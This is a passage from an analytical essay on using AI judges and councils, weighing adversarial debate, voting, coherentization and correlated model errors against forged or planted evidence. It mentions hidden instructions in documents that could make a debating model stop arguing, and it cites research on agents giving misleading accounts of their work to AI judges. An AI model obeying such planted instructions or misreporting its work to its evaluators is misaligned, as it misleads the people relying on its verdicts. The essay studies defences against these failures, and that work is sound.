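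Adversarial debate is most useful against evidence that is true but selective. The model arguing against the owner has a reason to bring up the thirty-one missing water samples if it can see the sampling log. Without the log, it knows no more about them than the judge does. An opponent can also answer an empty objection or point out that "permitted outflow" is a slanted description, although the detective-story experiments suggest that slanted presentation affects verdicts even when the other side can reply. Word limits and a judge who checks quotations should reduce this effect, but those experiments did not test whether they do.

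Forgery is harder for an opponent to expose. The tool in the experiment by Khan and colleagues confirmed that a quotation appeared in the story, and a similar tool would confirm that a quotation appeared in the owner's fake laboratory report. The word "verified" next to the quotation might even make the report more convincing. The opponent would again need evidence that the owner doesn't control.

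None of these experiments included hidden instructions. A judge that reads only the debate would see less of the owner's text. But both debaters would read all of that text, and if they are copies of one model, a hidden instruction that makes one clear the factory could also make the other stop arguing.

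## Combining independent judgments instead of structuring one

A cooperative debate usually ends by pooling several answers into one, and the pooling may be the most useful part. The council could skip the discussion, put the question about the fish to several judges separately, and combine their answers by arithmetic. Forecasters already do this with people, and *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* describes asking a diverse group instead of a single expert as best practice.

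Pooling is the main alternative to a deliberation protocol because it can use the same resources. If each rating takes one call, the council's matrix takes 60 calls, which is enough for 60 plain estimates.

### Pooled judgments before and after ACH

Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared the two approaches directly. People playing analysts judged the probabilities of three hypotheses before and after using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). After ACH, their probabilities were less consistent with one another and not significantly more accurate than a control group's. According to Karvetski and Mandel, averages of people's judgments from before ACH were more accurate than averages from after it, and the gap grew as the averages included more people.

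A gap that grows in this way suggests that ACH pushed people's errors in the same direction. As an invented example, suppose that people's estimates scatter by 20 percentage points around a value 5 points from the truth before ACH, and by 18 points around a value 10 points from the truth after it. One person's typical error is about 20.6 points in both cases. Averaging 25 people's estimates removes most of the scatter but none of the shared error, so the typical error of the average is 6.4 points before ACH and 10.6 points after it. The experiment's result may have another explanation, but a procedure that leaves individual accuracy unchanged can still make a group's average less accurate.

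Karvetski and colleagues also tested a method based on Bayes' theorem, which should have avoided the faults in ACH's scoring. It didn't improve accuracy either, and neither method helped people deal with correlated evidence. Making it more obvious that two clues repeated each other made ACH users more likely to count them separately. By contrast, pooling and correcting people's probabilities afterwards produced large gains in accuracy.

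### Making probabilities add up

The correction, called coherentization, replaces probabilities that break the rules of probability with the closest set that obeys them. Mandel and colleagues give the example of an analyst who assigns 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to four hypotheses, exactly one of which must be true. These add up to 1.2. Subtracting 0.05 from each gives the closest set that adds up to 1, which is 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. If the subtraction would make a probability negative, the method sets it to zero and takes the remainder from the others.

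This correction reduces the squared error whichever hypothesis is true. If the third is true, the squared errors of the original probabilities add up to 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.58, and those of the corrected ones add up to 0.57. If the first is true, the total falls from 0.98 to 0.97. The reduction is always 0.01 here because the excess of 0.2 was an error regardless of the answer.

Coherentization doesn't identify which hypothesis is right, and in this example it leaves their ranking unchanged. It also does nothing about manipulation that leaves the probabilities consistent. In the earlier detainee case, a selective informant moved the judge's estimate from 35 to 62 per cent. If the judge had then given the other side 38 per cent, the two estimates would have summed to 100 and coherentization would have changed neither.

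Mandel and colleagues reported that coherentizing and then averaging the judgments of their 50 analysts cut error by 61 per cent. A few analysts were enough to get most of the benefit. Going from one analyst to two, and from two to three, significantly raised the chance of a smaller error, but no later addition did.

Researchers have also tried giving more weight to people whose probabilities are coherent. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed experiments that included questions such as whether Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether it was one of the two. Someone who answers 70, 40 and 80 per cent has contradicted themselves, probably because they don't know the answer. Weighting by coherence often helped, but it sometimes reduced accuracy, especially when the weights were extreme, and coherence on one task was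 a poor predictor of accuracy on another. In the detainee experiment, coherence weighting did slightly worse than a plain average.

I expect coherence to be a poor guide to which language model to trust. A model asked for three percentages that add up to 100 can provide them however badly it has judged the evidence, and Collins and colleagues found that weighting by coherence works less well when the question format makes coherence trivial. The council could instead ask about each cause in a separate call. If the estimates then added up to 170 per cent, the council would at least know they were unreliable.

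### Voting over repeated samples

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Repeated sampling uses this variation by asking the question several times and keeping the most common answer. If the answer is a probability, the council would average the estimates instead. It could also collect one answer from each of several models.

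Voting amplifies whichever answer a model already tends to give. If a model picks the right one of two answers 60 per cent of the time, a majority of five samples is right 68 per cent of the time and a majority of 25 is right 85 per cent of the time. But if a misleading document has reduced the model's chance to 40 per cent, a majority of five is right 32 per cent of the time and a majority of 25 only 15 per cent, so taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

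### How much of debate's gain is voting

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of discussion from the effect of having several answers. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, on subjects including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. The researchers took a majority vote over the first answers, then let the copies debate for two, three or five rounds in three arrangements and took another vote at the end. The table gives average accuracy across the benchmarks.

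| Model | One answer | Best of the nine debate set-ups | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Voting alone therefore produced a larger gain than debate, with less computation. When every copy reads all the others' answers, two rounds of debate require fifteen answers, compared with five for the vote.

Qwen's average advantage from voting came from arithmetic and school mathematics, where voting scored 99 and 94 per cent. On the other five benchmarks, voting averaged 69.1 per cent, while two rounds of debate between copies that all read one another averaged 70.3 per cent. On arithmetic, five rounds of that debate reduced accuracy to 67 per cent, below the 81 per cent for a single answer.

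Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model in which each copy holds a belief about every possible answer and adds to it whenever another copy gives that answer. It works like an urn with six red balls and four black ones. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it and adds another of the same colour, over and over. The share of red balls may drift a long way in either direction, but its expected value stays at 60 per cent. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. If pₜ is a copy's belief in the right answer after round t, then

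E[pₜ | everything up to round t − 1] = pₜ₋₁

so debate is as likely to weaken a true belief as to strengthen it, in the sense that the gains and losses balance on average. Harmful flips then cancel beneficial revisions exactly.

This also suggests why a vote after debate can be worse than a vote before it. The copies are individually no more accurate after debating, but they have influenced one another, so their votes are no longer independent and fewer of their errors cancel out.

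However, the proof assumes much of what it concludes, because the copies in its model count answers and ignore reasons. If true arguments persuaded the copies more often than false ones, their accuracy would rise. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual copies stayed roughly flat, so the assumption seems about right for these small models from 2024. It may not hold for stronger models or for different models debating each other. Discussion did improve the mixed seven-judge panels that Carro and colleagues tested.

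Choi and colleagues improved debate by having copies keep an answer that matched the previous round's majority, or sometimes switch to the majority's answer. With Qwen this raised the average to about 76 per cent, slightly below voting. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) similarly shows each copy the majority's last answer. Using the majority's answer this way may help when no one is trying to mislead the copies, but when a forged document has misled most of them, it would pressure the ones that were still right to switch.

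### Comparisons with unequal computation

*SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar result for small models that judged whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-judge juries was right 89.61 per cent of the time, compared with 89.55 per cent for the best single judge, Phi-4, which needed a third as many runs. The jury's lead is probably not meaningful, since that jury was the best of ten. No debate did better than its strongest member.

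The more elaborate method used more computation in both comparisons and still did not clearly outperform the simpler one, so equalizing compute by removing the extra computation would be unlikely to help it.

The closest comparison for a matrix protocol is still the one by Liu and colleagues, in which a majority vote over three ordinary answers from Kimi K3 beat the protocol on both medical tasks. A fair test for the council would pool plain estimates that use as many tokens in total as the protocol, and compare the two methods on honest files and on files with planted evidence. Pooling might do better on the honest files but worse on those with planted evidence.

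### One falsehood and five judges

Suppose five judges each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 20 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when at least three of them are. The probability of that is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

or 5.8 per cent. Now suppose that 15 of those 20 percentage points come from a falsehood in the file that misleads all five judges at once. In the other 85 per cent of cases, each judge errs independently with a probability of 0.05/0.85, about 5.9 per cent. Each judge is still wrong 20 per cent of the time overall, but the majority is now wrong about 15.2 per cent of the time.

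| Number of judges | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, shared falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 15.2% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 15.0% |

Voting removes random errors but not errors caused by a shared deception, so adding judges to the council never brings the error rate below 15 per cent.

The shared falsehood also makes agreement misleading. A unanimous verdict from five judges is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but 19 per cent of the time with the shared falsehood. In theiatter case, a split verdict has a wrong majority less than 1 per cent of the time, and nearly all the remaining errors come from everyone believing the same lie. Real panels also split because questions are hard, so the council shouldn't treat disagreement as reassuring, but it can infer very little from unanimity among judges who read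 the same forged report.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that taking extra samples from AI judges gives only partial protection against misleading accounts of an AI agent's work.

### How independent different models are

Using models from different companies does not fully solve this problem, because they make many of the same mistakes even when nobody is deceiving them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model alone. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

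Statisticians summarise this overlap with an effective number of votes. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which equals n when errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The five judges misled by a shared falsehood in the example above have a correlation of about 0.71 and are worth 1.3 votes. The number describes how much averaging reduces random variation. It doesn't predict a panel's accuracy, which also depends on how good the judges are.

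Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent votes. Their majority was right 72 per cent of the time, about the same as the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

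Some of those shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the 100 people often disagreed too. But the nine judges were also worth only 2.0 independent votes on a separate test with less ambiguous answers, in which they picked the better of two responses. The panel scored 92.7 per cent on that test, and the best single judge scored 95.5 per cent.

Kohli found that when all nine models were asked to reason step by step, the correlation rose to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2 per cent. Like the ACH result, this suggests that a common procedure can make judges' errors more alike, which matters for a deliberation protocol. Choosing models from different companies helped only a little, because pairs from the same company were only slightly more alike than the rest. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

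Stronger models are not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer judges on choosing the better of two responses, using 400 pairs from a general benchmark and 300 from a safety benchmark.

| Panel | Effective votes (general / safety) | Majority right, general | Majority right, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 / 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
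| Five small open models | 2.8 / 2.3 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| The five open models and six frontier models | 3.8 / 3.1 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

Mixing strong and weak models made the panel more independent, mostly because weak judges make more errors and so add different ones. The mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than the three strong models' vote on the general pairs and more accurate on the safety pairs, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

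A low correlation can also be falsely reassuring. Hossain and colleagues simulated a ten-judge panel in which half the judges shared a weakness that made the majority wrong on up to a fifth of the questions. As the verdicts became less reliable, the measured correlation fell and the apparent number of independent votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. A manipulation that works on only some models could have the same effect.

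### Separating the judges' evidence

All these correlations were measured on questions that nobody had tampered with, so they reflect what the models have in common. A planted document adds another shared source of error, and using different models does little to remove it. The verifiers that Jeffries tested came from three companies, yet the same faulty tool output misled them all. Using different models should help more against tricks that depend on one model's quirks, such as a hidden instruction that only some models follow.

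Before paying for several models, the council should test them on past cases with known answers. This would also show which single model is best, and in several of the studies above, the best single model matched or outperformed the panel.

Giving judges different evidence can keep them from relying on the same falsehood. If one judge reads the owner's laboratory report and another reads test results from the frozen fish, one forgery can't mislead both. This works only if the judges' documents don't come from the same source.

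The council could also split its twenty documents among five judges, four each. Dealing them out at random would be a mistake, because there is an 86 per cent chance that the owner's four documents would reach at least three of the judges, a majority. Giving all four to the same judge limits the owner to one vote in five.

Splitting the file means each judge knows less. Suppose a judge who reads all of an honest file is right 80 per cent of the time, a judge who reads a fifth of it is right 65 per cent of the time, and the judges' errors are independent. A majority of five judges who each read a fifth is then right 76 per cent of the time, which is worse than the single judge who reads everything. If a forgery deceives one of the five, the majority is still right 56 per cent of the time, whereas a single judge who reads the whole file gets the answer wrong if the forgery deceives them. Whether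 splitting is better overall depends on how often the council expects forgeries.

The more serious objection is that splitting the file can hide signs of deception. A judge with the nine clean water samples would not see the log that lists forty samples. No judge could notice the contradiction, so a vote among the five would not reveal it.

Leaving out one party's documents at a time avoids most of this problem. One judge estimates the probability from the whole file, then fresh copies of the model estimate it again, each without one party's documents. Suppose the probability that the factory killed the fish is 30 per cent with the whole file and 70 per cent without the owner's four documents. The council would then know that its conclusion depends on those four, and could have them checked before it decides. The owner may still be telling the truth, and his documents may be the best evidence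 in the file. None of the pooling studies above tested this method, though it would take only a few extra runs.
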